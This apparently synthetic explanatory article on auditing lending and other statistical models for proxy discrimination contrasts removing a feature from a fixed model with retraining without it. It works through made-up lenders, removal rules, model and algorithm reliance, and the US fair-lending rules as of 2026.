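# Testing for discrimination by removing a feature from a fixed model or by retraining without it

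## Models, learning algorithms and the features they use

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what premium to charge or whom to interview. Such a model takes recorded facts about a person and returns a score or a decision. Feature removal is a way of auditing a model for discrimination. The auditor removes one recorded fact, such as the applicant's ZIP code, and measures how the results change for different groups of people. The auditor can remove it from the finished model or from the data used to build the model.

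Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its training data are records of past borrowers, including each one's income, debts, address and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm, *a*, is a procedure that finds patterns in the training data that go with repayment and returns a model, *m*. The model is a fixed rule that takes a new applicant's details and returns a prediction. It doesn't change until somebody runs the algorithm again. In ordinary speech "the algorithm" can mean either the learning algorithm or the model, but much of what follows depends on the distinction. The notation comes from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of what researchers have meant by that phrase.

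A model can learn the prejudices reflected in its training data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier selections had done so.

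The lender example is also realistic. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an American online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. The platform's software makes approval and pricing decisions without human involvement. The auditors had records of 79,251 loans from 2019, including every risk variable the platform's model used.

A *feature* is a recorded attribute of a person that a model may take as input, such as income or ZIP code. A *protected attribute*, written *T*, is a trait such as race or sex on which law or morality restricts basing decisions. A *proxy*, written *P*, is a feature that can stand in for a protected attribute, as ZIP code can for race in a segregated city. There is disagreement about what else makes a feature a proxy, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition "far from obvious". The *score* is the number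 the model returns. The *group gap* is the mean score of the better-scored group minus the mean score of the other group.

A made-up lender shows how these fit together. Its model uses two features, yearly income in thousands of dollars and whether the applicant lives in the north or the south of the city:

score = 500 + 2 × income + 40 (if the applicant lives in the north)

Of 1,000 applicants, half live in the north and have an average income of 80, and half live in the south and have an average income of 50. The applicants are split equally between groups A and B. Four in five members of group A live in the north, but only one in five members of group B do. The two groups have the same average income within each district. Overall, group A has an average income of 74 and an average score of 680, and group B has an average income of 56 and an average score of 620. The average scores differ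 by 60 points, although the formula contains no term for group membership.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Whether a gap like that is unlawful is a separate matter, and US law has two ways of getting there.

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes disparate treatment in lending as treating two applicants with identical credit-risk factors differently because of one applicant's class. A score formula with a term for race would be a clear example.

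*Disparate impact* concerns a practice that is neutral on its face but burdens one group disproportionately. Coots and colleagues explain that the plaintiff must identify a specific policy or practice that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that it needs the practice for a legitimate objective. Courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business objective that justifies a disparity in lending outcomes.

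How much of this still applies to credit is unsettled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 now prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. From 1977 the regulation under the Act, Regulation B, allowed for disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for the regulation, reversed that in April 2026. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency says the Act does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The official commentary in the rule still bars credit scoring systems from using any prohibited ground except age as a variable. Under the commentary, a neutral criterion also remains unlawful if it functions as a proxy and somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour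 people based on a protected characteristic.

Lenders can still face disparate impact claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under a number of state laws, as the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. Two civil rights and community development organisations also sued over the change on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

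### Looking at people who have a feature, and setting it

An auditor can measure how living in the north affects an applicant's score by removing that feature from the fixed model or by retraining the model without it, and the two methods can give different results.

*Conditioning* on a feature means looking only at the people who have a certain value of it. The auditor sorts the made-up lender's applicants by district and compares their average scores. Northerners average 500 + 160 + 40 = 700 and southerners average 500 + 100 = 600, a difference of 100 points.

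*Intervening* on a feature means setting its value and leaving everything else unchanged. Here the auditor takes all 1,000 applications, writes "north" in every one, and runs them through the model without changing the incomes. The average income is 65, so the average score is 500 + 130 + 40 = 670. With "south" in every application, the average is 630. The difference is 40 points, which is the weight the formula gives to the district.

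| Method | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: average the applicants who live there | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Intervening: set the district for every applicant | 670 | 630 | 40 |

The other 60 points in the first row come from income. Northerners earn more, so knowing that somebody lives in the north gives some information about that person's pay. Setting the district by hand breaks that link. In the notation of causal modelling, Tschantz writes the score distribution as Pr[*Ŷ* | *P* = *p*] under conditioning and Pr[*Ŷ* | do(*P* = *p*)] under intervention, where *Ŷ* is the model's output. The two generally differ, but they are equal if the auditor fixes all the inputs at once, because there are then no other inputs left to infer.

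Conditioning on a feature can be misleading even when the model does not use that feature. If the 40 points are removed from the formula, the model ignores the district altogether, but northerners still outscore southerners by 60 points on average. An auditor who compared only the averages might attribute this gap to the district.

Intervening on a model's input differs from intervening in the world. If a southerner moved north, they might get a better-paid job, and the score would then rise by more than 40 points. Tschantz distinguishes an intervention that holds the other features fixed from one that lets them respond. Here "intervening" always means changing only the model's input.

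The same distinction applies to the protected attribute. Conditioning on group membership shows the 60-point gap between A and B, but intervening on it has no effect because the formula does not use it as an input. Coots and colleagues make this point about real audits: a regression that adjusts for every variable in a race-blind lending model will correctly find that race has no effect of its own on the decision. This finding is accurate about the model's inputs, but it is rather weak evidence that the model does not discriminate.

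### Why leaving out race is not enough

The obvious precaution against discrimination is to keep the protected attribute out of the data. Researchers call this *blindness* or *fairness through unawareness*, and lenders practise it because the law requires it. Few researchers think it is enough. The usual explanation is that the information in the missing column is still spread across the remaining columns, which Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call a redundant encoding in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*.

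*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on detecting proxies by a researcher at a lending company, uses Bayes' rule in its odds form. The odds that a person belongs to a group, given the value of a feature, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of that value's frequency inside the group to its frequency outside it. For the made-up lender, the odds that an applicant belongs to group A start at 1 to 1. A northern address is four times as common in group A as in group B, so it raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second feature with a ratio of four, such as the bank where the applicant keeps an account, raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A third raises the probability above 98 percent.

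This multiplication assumes that the features are unrelated within each group. Real features overlap, so each new one adds less than the multiplication implies, but a real lender may have thousands of them.

Some features reveal little about group membership until they are combined with another feature. In an example from Tschantz, the language a person speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant once the country is known. Other features are weak evidence about most people but strong evidence about a few. Sharma describes a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. Its overall correlation with membership may be low, but every "yes" identifies a member with certainty. Reviewing features one by one for high correlations, roughly as lenders have done, can miss both kinds.

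A model can come to track race without anyone intending it, because the learning algorithm favors whatever improves the prediction. Suppose that members of group B have repaid less often for a reason missing from the records, such as having no relatives who could help out in a bad month. Any combination of features that separates B from A will then improve the prediction, and the algorithm will tend to put weight on it. In *Predictably Unequal?*, a study of US mortgages, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call this "triangulation" of the excluded characteristic. They distinguish it from a more innocent way in which better statistics can change outcomes by race, where a flexible model captures real structure in how the permitted features relate to default.

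In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess left race out of models that predict default. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, this did nothing to close the gap in predicted default rates between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They then also removed the ten other factors most correlated with race, including education level and property type, and the gap narrowed only slightly.

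That result is strong evidence against blindness as a way of closing gaps, but weaker evidence that the models reconstructed race. A gap can remain without any reconstruction because income and debt, which lenders use lawfully, differ between groups and also predict default. In the made-up example, if the district were removed from the formula, the income term alone would still keep the groups 36 points apart. A more direct way to check whether the protected attribute can be recovered is to train a second model to predict it from all the other features, as Ceccon and colleagues do. They measure the model's success by the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recovery. Even a high value shows only that the information is available, not whether the lending model uses it.

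A model may also recover a removed feature only partly from the features that remain. The lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited left out race and gender, as the law requires. If it had priced risk accurately, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The auditors could not see the platform's own risk score, so they trained a blind model on the same features. They traced the differences in part to errors in estimating risk, which was set too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. The errors therefore favoured Black borrowers, which one would not expect from the usual warnings about proxies. If the features had allowed full recovery of gender, a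 good learning algorithm would have avoided the error for women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but it would be illegal. The audit covered only one platform and relied on estimates of race and gender based largely on names.

### Taking a feature out

When a model does not use the protected attribute, an auditor is therefore left to examine the other features. Auditors and lenders both suspect some of these of being proxies for the attribute. Sharma reports that lenders typically remove a feature once they have flagged it as a proxy, and that the model predicts less well as a result.

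An auditor who suspects a feature can remove it from the model itself or from the training data. At the made-up lender, an analyst could open the formula and disable the 40 points for a northern address, leaving the 2 points per thousand dollars of income unchanged. Or the analyst could delete the district column from the records of past borrowers and run the learning algorithm again, which may change the 2 points to some other number. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) uses the second method on US mortgage data, removing a feature and re-estimating the model before measuring fairness again. Tschantz describes an experiment of the first kind, which deliberately does not retrain the model, and adds that an investigator with a question about the learning algorithm would retrain instead.

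## The two tests and what each measures

Let *D* be the training data, with a row for each past borrower and a column for each feature and for the outcome. The learning algorithm *a* turns *D* into a model, *m* = *a*(*D*). Let *P* be the suspected feature and *X′* all the other features, so a person's score is *m*(*X′*, *P*).

The *fixed-model test* keeps *m* and takes away the information in *P* at the input. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the auditor needs a *removal rule*, a convention for what the model receives instead of the real value. A simple rule gives everyone the feature's average, *p̄*. The auditor then compares

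*m*(*X′*, *P*) with *m*(*X′*, *p̄*).

The *retraining test* deletes the column for *P* from the training data, leaving *D*₋P, and runs the algorithm again. The auditor compares

*a*(*D*) with *a*(*D*₋P).

Both tests compare a chosen measure, such as the group gap, with and without the feature *P*. The *model-level effect* is the gap under the original model minus the gap after removing *P* from that model without retraining. The *algorithm-level effect* is the original gap minus the gap under a model retrained without *P*. An effect is positive if the feature widened the gap and negative if it narrowed the gap.

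We can run the fixed-model test with just the made-up lender's formula. Half the applicants live in the north, so replacing the district with its average gives everyone 20 points, and the score becomes 520 + 2 × income. Group A now averages 668 and group B 632. The gap falls from 60 points to 36, so the model-level effect is 24 points.

The retraining test requires the training data and the algorithm, because the original formula doesn't show what weight the new one will give income. The groups' average incomes differ by 18, so if the new formula uses only income, the new gap will be 18 times its weight on income. The gap will be 36 again only if that weight is still 2.

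In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) place 26 methods of explaining models in one framework, where each method removes features and records what changes. They count training a separate model without the feature as one way of removing it. They also note that the separate model's predictions are not based on the original model, which is why the two tests differ.

### An experiment on whole data sets

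A model can use a proxy, and its scores can correlate with a protected attribute, without the first fact explaining the second. The correlation might come from some other part of the model, as most of the made-up lender's gap comes from income. Tschantz calls the use of a proxy "consequential" when it does produce the correlation, and he describes an experiment that would show it:

1. The auditor gathers many data sets, each containing many people.
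2. The auditor randomly assigns each data set, as a whole, to a control group or an experimental group.
3. In the control group, the model scores everyone with all the features present. In the experimental group, the auditor first eliminates *P*, for example by replacing it with its average.
4. The auditor checks each data set for a correlation between the scores and the protected attribute *T*.
5. If significantly fewer data sets in the experimental group show a correlation, the model's use of *P* causes correlations.

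Tschantz calls this experiment second-order because it tests whether a causation (*P* affects the score) causes a correlation (the score goes with *T*). In an ordinary drug trial, the units are patients and the outcome is an attribute of each patient, such as blood pressure. Here the units are data sets, and the outcome is a relationship between scores and *T* that no single person has. The auditor also manipulates a relationship, by switching on or off the influence of *P* on the score. The only earlier work on second-order causation that Tschantz could find deals with functional explanations in evolutionary biology, where a causation causes an attribute.

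In practice, the experiment would work better if it compared the size of the gap instead of counting correlations. Removing the district reduces the made-up lender's gap from 60 points to 36, but in a large data set 36 points is still an obvious correlation, so the count might not fall. Random assignment also matters less than it does in medicine, because an auditor can score the same data set both with and without *P*, while a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

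The experiment tests a fixed model's use of *P*, so the model *m* is the same in both groups of data sets. To test the *algorithm's* use of *P*, Tschantz would retrain for each data set, with *P* removed from those in the experimental group. The results can differ because a model may produce a correlation with race by using ZIP code, even though the same algorithm, trained without ZIP codes, would have produced an equal correlation from other features.

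### Model reliance and algorithm reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, draw the same line in terms of accuracy. They start from a model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, such as the average squared error. Their *model reliance* is a ratio of two losses:

MR(*m*) = *e*_switch / *e*_orig

The denominator is the model's ordinary expected loss. The numerator is the expected loss when the auditor keeps each person's outcome and other features but replaces their *P* with that of another person chosen at random. A sample of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) such pairings, and the auditor can average the loss over all of them. The swap leaves the overall distribution of *P* unchanged but makes *P* useless for predicting the outcome.

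A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the loss, and 2 means that scrambling doubles it. Values below 1 are odd but can occur when a model treats a feature as a good sign and it is really a bad one, so that random values produce a lower loss than the true ones.

Fisher and colleagues contrast removing a feature from a fixed model with a common procedure that trains one model on all the data and another without the feature, then compares their losses. They call the result *algorithm reliance* because the same algorithm produces both models. They argue that a number computed from two models doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

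The argument seems right. The retrained model doesn't take *P* as an input, so its loss depends on what the algorithm did with the remaining features. If the two losses are nearly equal, the comparison can't show whether the original model hardly used *P* or used it heavily and the algorithm then found a replacement.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which proposes a method called "remove and retrain", acknowledges that the retrained model is no longer the one it set out to explain. It argues for retraining anyway, since a fixed model may do badly on altered inputs simply because they look unlike anything in its training data. A drop in accuracy then needn't mean that the model has lost useful information. The same objection applies to model reliance, because swapping values at random can create combinations that no real person could have. *Trustworthy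 Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin later co-wrote, calls such unrestricted swaps flawed for this reason.

In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) describe the same distinction as one between "predictive sensitivity" and "model necessity". They compare the two to a coefficient and its t-statistic in ordinary regression. The coefficient describes how strongly the prediction responds to a feature, while the t-statistic also reflects whether other features carry the same information.

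A method is a retraining test if the learning algorithm runs again after the feature is changed or removed, whatever the method is called. *Permuting* a feature means shuffling its values among people, and it usually refers to a test on a fixed model. But Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, shuffle the feature and then train a new model on the shuffled data. Their "permutation" score therefore comes from a retraining test, as does their "occlusion" score, for which they delete the column.

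### What the best possible predictor would lose

A third quantity belongs to neither the model nor the algorithm. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, object that a feature of great predictive value can look unimportant just because a particular algorithm makes little use of it. They define importance as a property of the population instead:

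ψ = *V*(*f*₀) − *V*(*f*₀,₋P)

Here *V* measures how well a rule predicts in the population, such as the share of correct classifications, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the rule explains, or the chance that the rule ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The function *f*₀ is the best possible predictor that can use all the features, and *f*₀,₋P is the best possible one without *P*. Since a predictor that can use all the features can also ignore *P*, ψ is never negative.

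*Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) works this out for a small case. The outcome is β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ plus noise, the two features each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. Measured by squared error, the importance of *X*₁ is

β₁²(1 − ρ²)σ².

If the features are uncorrelated, *X*₁ has its full importance of β₁²σ². At a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of that remains, because *X*₂ supplies most of the same information. As the features become identical, the importance falls to zero, however large β₁ is.

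Nobody knows the best possible predictor, so in practice researchers estimate ψ by training flexible models with and without the feature. This looks like a retraining test, but the models serve only as approximations of *f*₀ and *f*₀,₋P. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) treats the loss from retraining as a property of the fitted models, which approaches the population value only if both models approach the best possible ones. A lender that insists on a simple linear formula may never come close to the best possible predictor. If a feature's relation to repayment is curved, the formula may gain nothing from it even though a better predictor would.

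In an audit, ψ can therefore describe how much a feature could contribute to predicting repayment, but not how any lender used it. The lender's model may omit a feature with a large ψ, or place half its total weight on a feature whose ψ is zero.

### Two identical features

The smallest example of this has two features that are always equal, *X*₁ = *X*₂, and an outcome *Y* equal to both. Tschantz uses it to make a point about omitted variables, but the two tests can also give different results on it.

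The learning algorithm is *ridge regression*, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict *Y* perfectly, so the penalty decides between them. Weights of 1 and 0 incur a penalty proportional to 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 incur one proportional to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The algorithm therefore divides the weight equally. (The penalty also pulls the weights slightly below these values, which the figures here ignore.)

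Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the outcome *Y* averages 55 in group A and 45 in group B. Overall, *Y* has an average of 50 and a variance of 400. The original model reproduces *Y* exactly, so its group gap is 10.

In the fixed-model test, the auditor replaces *X*₁ by its average of 50, so the score becomes 25 + 0.5 × *X*₂. A person whose outcome is 70 now scores 60, because the score responds only half as strongly as before. The gap falls to 5. In the retraining test, the algorithm has only *X*₂ and gives it a weight of 1. That person scores 70 again and the gap is still 10.

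| | Score | Group gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 × *X*₁ + 0.5 × *X*₂ | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed model, *X*₁ replaced by its average | 25 + 0.5 × *X*₂ | 5 | 100 |
| Model retrained without *X*₁ | *X*₂ | 10 | 0 |

The model-level effect of *X*₁ is 5 and its algorithm-level effect is 0. Both are correct, because the model puts half its weight on *X*₁ and the algorithm could have produced the same scores without it. The population-level importance is also 0, because the best predictor is just as accurate without *X*₁.

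The ratio form of model reliance is undefined here because the original loss is zero. Fisher and colleagues also allow a version that takes the difference between the losses. Swapping *X*₁ between random people raises the average squared error from 0 to 200, so the difference is 200. (Swapping gives a larger error than averaging because the random values add their own noise.) But the result depends on the removal rule. If the auditor swapped *X*₁ only between people with the same *X*₂, the error would stay at 0, because those people also have the same *X*₁.

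The example also shows that retraining without one feature at a time can miss where a gap comes from. An auditor who tests *X*₁ and *X*₂ separately this way finds an effect of zero for each, although the two together produce the whole gap. The fixed-model test finds 5 for each, which adds up to the full 10.

The fixed-model test has a different weakness, which appears if the lender uses *lasso regression*. This method penalises the absolute size of the weights, so an equal split and weights of 1 and 0 receive the same penalty. Tschantz notes that the weights are highly unstable in this situation and that lasso may give either feature a weight of zero. The model-level effect of *X*₁ could then be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on chance in training, while its algorithm-level effect remains 0. A model-level effect that is accurate for one model can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect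 in the next model the same lender trains.

Real features are rarely exact copies, but a similar pattern appears when they are only correlated. In a simulation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), measures that trained a new model gave two features less importance as their correlation rose, but measures that shuffled a fixed model's inputs did not.

### One person's score, the group gap and accuracy

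With either test, the auditor still has to choose which outcome to measure. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, develops a family of measures of how much an input influences a system's outputs. Kaya (2018), in lecture slides on the method, writes out versions for one person's decision, for a group's rate of favorable decisions, and for the difference between two groups' rates. Each version replaces the input with a random value. For one person, the influence is the probability that the replacement changes the decision. For two groups, it is the difference between their rates before the replacement minus the difference afterwards.

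A feature can affect every individual's score without affecting the gap between groups. In the made-up lender's fixed-model test, every northerner loses 20 points and every southerner gains 20. Group A is four-fifths northern, so it loses 12 points on average, while group B gains 12, for a total effect of 24 points on the gap. If both groups had been half northern, each person's score would still have moved by 20 points, but the gap wouldn't have changed. A rejected applicant might well care about those 20 points, but an auditor would learn nothing from them about a disparity between the groups.

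Several papers measure how removing a feature changes group disparities. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) describes varying one input while holding the others fixed, then attributing the resulting change in disparity to that input. It notes that this requires access to the model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, shuffles each feature repeatedly and records the change in a fairness score. One version of that score compares how often the model correctly identifies positive cases in each group.

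Most measures of feature importance in the literature, however, are based on how much a feature contributes to accuracy. This is true of both model reliance and population-level importance, so a high value of either is not itself evidence of discrimination. Removing income from a credit model would probably make it less accurate, because income helps to predict repayment. Removing a feature that predicts repayment only because it reveals race would also make the model less accurate, so the loss of accuracy does not distinguish the two cases. If anything, the lender can cite the loss as evidence that the feature serves a legitimate purpose.

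A feature can contribute to the gap between groups even if retraining without it leaves accuracy unchanged. In the example of the identical features, retraining without *X*₁ doesn't reduce accuracy, yet *X*₁ accounts for half of the original model's gap. A model may also have learned to rely on a feature that tracks group membership but doesn't predict the outcome. Removing that feature could both narrow the gap and improve the predictions.

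Little and colleagues measured both accuracy and group bias. They simulated 1,000 people with ten features, of which the first five predicted the outcome and only the first two were related to the protected attribute. Leaving any one of the first five out of training made the predictions worse, but only the first two had a strong effect on bias. They built that pattern into the data, so the simulation can show that their scores work but not how common the pattern is.

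They also applied the deletion version to two standard data sets, with gender as the protected attribute. In German credit records, the length and size of the loan improved prediction without adding to bias. In American income data, being recorded as a husband contributed most to bias, which is unsurprising because that category almost determines gender. Hours worked per week affected both accuracy and bias.

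*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) reports a similarly mixed case from criminal justice. A model that predicted whether people would reoffend within two years gave much more importance to the number of prior offenses in a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men. Its false positive rate was about 1 percent higher for them than for the population. Retraining without the prior offenses moderately reduced the disparity but made the model noticeably less accurate. The paper cautions that a feature can matter more for one group than for others without any disparity in fairness between them.

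## Removing the feature from a fixed model

Because the fixed-model test doesn't require the training data or the learning algorithm, even an outsider can run it, given a set of applicants and some way of sending them through the model. The steps are:

1. Choose the feature to remove.
2. Choose the population of applicants.
3. Choose the removal rule.
4. Choose the outcome, such as one person's score, the share of decisions that change or the group gap.
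5. Run the model on every applicant twice, once with the real feature and once with its replacement.
6. Report the change and its uncertainty.

The feature is usually a single input, but it can also be a value the model calculates from its inputs. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) treat a model as a program and search its intermediate calculations for proxies. In one of their examples, a bank offers loans to people in mostly white ZIP codes. To disguise this, it also offers them to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and probably won't accept. The auditor should remove the step that sorts ZIP codes by race rather than the whole ZIP code, because a bank can also select ZIP codes in a way unrelated to race. But finding such a step requires access to the model's code.

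The removal rule and the group gap both depend on the choice of population. Tschantz imagines a hiring model marketed worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. One of its features has no correlation with a protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Whether the auditor finds a proxy depends on whose data they use. The best choice is usually the people the model scores, since they are the ones it can harm.

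For the uncertainty, Datta and colleagues give a simple calculation for their measure of influence, the probability that a random replacement changes the decision. With 100,000 applicants there are 10 billion pairs of people to try, so they sample. To come within α of the full average, except with probability β, they need a sample of

*n* ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²)

pairs. An error of at most one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,450 pairs, however many applicants there are. This covers only the error from sampling pairs. If the applicants are themselves a sample of a larger population, the auditor can redraw them at random many times and recompute the effect, keeping the model the same. Neither calculation covers the variation between one training run and the next.

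### What the model receives instead

A second made-up lender shows how much depends on the removal rule. Its model is

score = 0.5 × *X* + 0.5 × *P*

where *X* is income and *P* is an index of how prosperous the applicant's neighbourhood is. Both are standardised, meaning that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. One applicant has an income one standard deviation below average (*X* = −1) and lives in a neighbourhood 1.5 standard deviations below average (*P* = −1.5). The score is −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25.

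The table shows what happens to this applicant under each rule. As before, *X′* stands for all the other features, which here means income, and lower-case letters stand for one person's values.

| Removal rule | The model's output after removal | What replaces *P* = −1.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *m*(*x′*, *p*) | nothing | −1.25 |
| Missing value | *m*(*x′*, missing) | a code for "unknown" | undefined for this model |
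| Mean | *m*(*x′*, *p̄*) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Swap | *m*(*x′*, *p\**), where *p\** depends on *p* | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| Random permutation | average of *m*(*x′*, *P*) over everyone's *P* | a random applicant's value | −0.5 on average |
| Conditional average | average of *m*(*x′*, *P*) over people with *X′* = *x′* | values averaging −0.8 | −0.9 |

This lender's formula can't run if the value is left blank. Some other models accept a code for missing data, but how they handle it depends on their training. Covert and colleagues describe a method that blanks out features during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as "unknown" rather than as a real value. The output then approximates a prediction from the remaining features alone. Without such training, a blank can itself carry information. If past borrowers who left the address empty often had no fixed address and often defaulted, the model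 may lower the score of anyone whose address the auditor deletes.

Mean replacement gives everyone the same value, the feature's average. Some methods use zero or another baseline instead. The auditor has to assume that the model behaves sensibly at the chosen value and that the value is a fair point of comparison. Zero is the average of a standardised index, but for income in thousands of dollars it means no income. An average may also describe nobody, as with the first lender's districts, where it falls halfway between living in the north and not living there. The choice of baseline affects each person's score, but in a linear model like this one it doesn't affect the group gap, because everyone receives the same constant.

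A swap doesn't fully remove a feature, though it is the natural choice for one with two values, such as north and south. Covert and colleagues require that after a removal, two people who differ only in the removed feature get the same output. Someone with our applicant's income but a neighbourhood index of +1.5 scores +0.25 before a swap to −1.5 and −1.25 after it. This person and our applicant have traded scores, so anybody who knows the rule can still tell who lives where. Covert and colleagues object on this ground to a version of LIME, a popular tool for explaining predictions, that replaces a feature's value with one drawn from the values the person does *not* have. A swap does measure how sensitive the model is to the feature, but it reverses the feature's contribution instead of deleting it, so its effect on a group gap isn't comparable to that of a removal.

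In a linear model, random permutation gives the same result on average as mean replacement, but the applicant's score varies from shuffle to shuffle, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two rules can therefore give different results when the outcome is a decision. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least −0.6 and the features are normally distributed. Mean replacement turns the applicant's rejection into an approval, whereas under random permutation the lender approves the applicant in 58 percent of draws.

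Conditional averaging draws replacement values only from people with the same other features. If the average of *P* among people with income *X* is 0.8 × *X*, applicants with an income of −1 have an average index of −0.8, so the score is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. With the same cutoff, the model approves the applicant in 16 percent of draws.

This rule is the hardest to carry out. With one other feature, the auditor can find plenty of people with a similar value, but with several hundred features no two applicants match. Covert and colleagues list several approximations. The auditor can use a generative model to fill in plausible values, or average over the branches of a decision tree, weighted by how many people follow each one. The auditor can also train a second model to reproduce the first one's scores without the feature. Although this involves some training, it still tests the fixed model,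 because the second model learns to imitate the lender's scores rather than to predict repayment.

### Why no rule is simply correct

Removing the neighbourhood index raises the applicant's score by 0.75 under mean replacement and by 0.35 under conditional averaging. Both calculations are correct, but they remove different amounts of the applicant's index of −1.5. Of that index, −0.8 is what one would expect from the applicant's income, and the other −0.7 is how much poorer the neighbourhood is than expected. Mean replacement removes both parts, while conditional averaging removes only the −0.7 and keeps the part predicted from income.

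Covert and colleagues argue for conditional averaging. If the output after a removal is supposed to be the model's expected output given what the auditor still knows about the person, then only the conditional average is consistent with the axioms of probability. They also show that with this rule, the results can be interpreted as the amount of information a feature carries. Under some conditions, it gives the same scores as retraining.

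But this can be a drawback for an auditor. The closer the correlation between income and neighbourhood gets to 1, the smaller the effect measured by conditional averaging, and if the two features are identical, the measured effect is zero. An applicant who asks whether the lender's formula marked them down for their address would get a misleading answer, because conditional averaging correctly measures what the address adds to the other information in the file rather than how the formula uses it. Mean replacement suits that question better, but it scores poor applicants as if they all lived in average neighbourhoods.

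A claim like "the feature raised the score by 0.75" is incomplete without the rule used to remove the feature. Testing two rules takes little work, and if the results differ in sign, the finding depends on the choice of rule.

### Applicants who do not exist

Some removal rules also create less realistic combinations of features than others. Among applicants with an income of −1, the neighbourhood index averages −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is √(1 − 0.8²). The swap gave our applicant an index of +1.5, which is 3.8 standard deviations above that average. If the features follow bell curves, only about one in 16,000 people with this income live in a neighbourhood that prosperous. Random permutation has the same problem to a lesser degree. About one in six draws puts the applicant more than three standard deviations above the average for their income. Mean replacement puts the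 applicant only 1.3 standard deviations above it.

This does no harm for the made-up lender, because its linear formula gives each point of *P* the same weight everywhere. But suppose a rival lender's model uses the same formula but subtracts 2 points whenever income is −1 or lower and the index is +1.5 or higher. Fewer than one real applicant in 100,000 meets both conditions, so the two models give practically everyone the same score. The swap, however, raises our applicant's score from −1.25 to +0.25 under the first model and lowers it to −1.75 under the rival's. An auditor would conclude that a poor neighbourhood hurts the applicant at the first lender and helps at the rival.

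Such a corner can arise without anyone planning it. A flexible learning algorithm fits the data it has, and where it has none, the model's output is largely a by-product of the method. A lender who expected a swap test could also create such a corner deliberately.

The swap correctly shows that the rival's model would give −1.75 to such a person if one ever applied, but this is poor evidence of how the lender treats its actual applicants. Conditional averaging avoids the problem in principle because it uses only values that occur together, provided that the auditor has estimated those values well. With the other rules, the auditor can at least check how many real applicants resemble the altered ones and leave out replacements that produce an applicant unlike any real one.

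### Holding the other features fixed or letting them change

None of these rules changes the applicant's income. Datta and colleagues also hold every other input fixed when they define *influence*. They call a feature influential if some change in it alone changes the output. Because one such change is enough, however unlikely, they add the probability measure described above.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the other features respond, as income might after a move to a better neighbourhood. In their definition, a model shows no proxy discrimination if

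Pr[*Ŷ* | do(*P* = *p*)] = Pr[*Ŷ* | do(*P* = *p′*)]

for every pair of values *p* and *p′*, where the intervention happens out in the world and the features that *P* causes move with it. The change in the output is the *total effect* of *P*.

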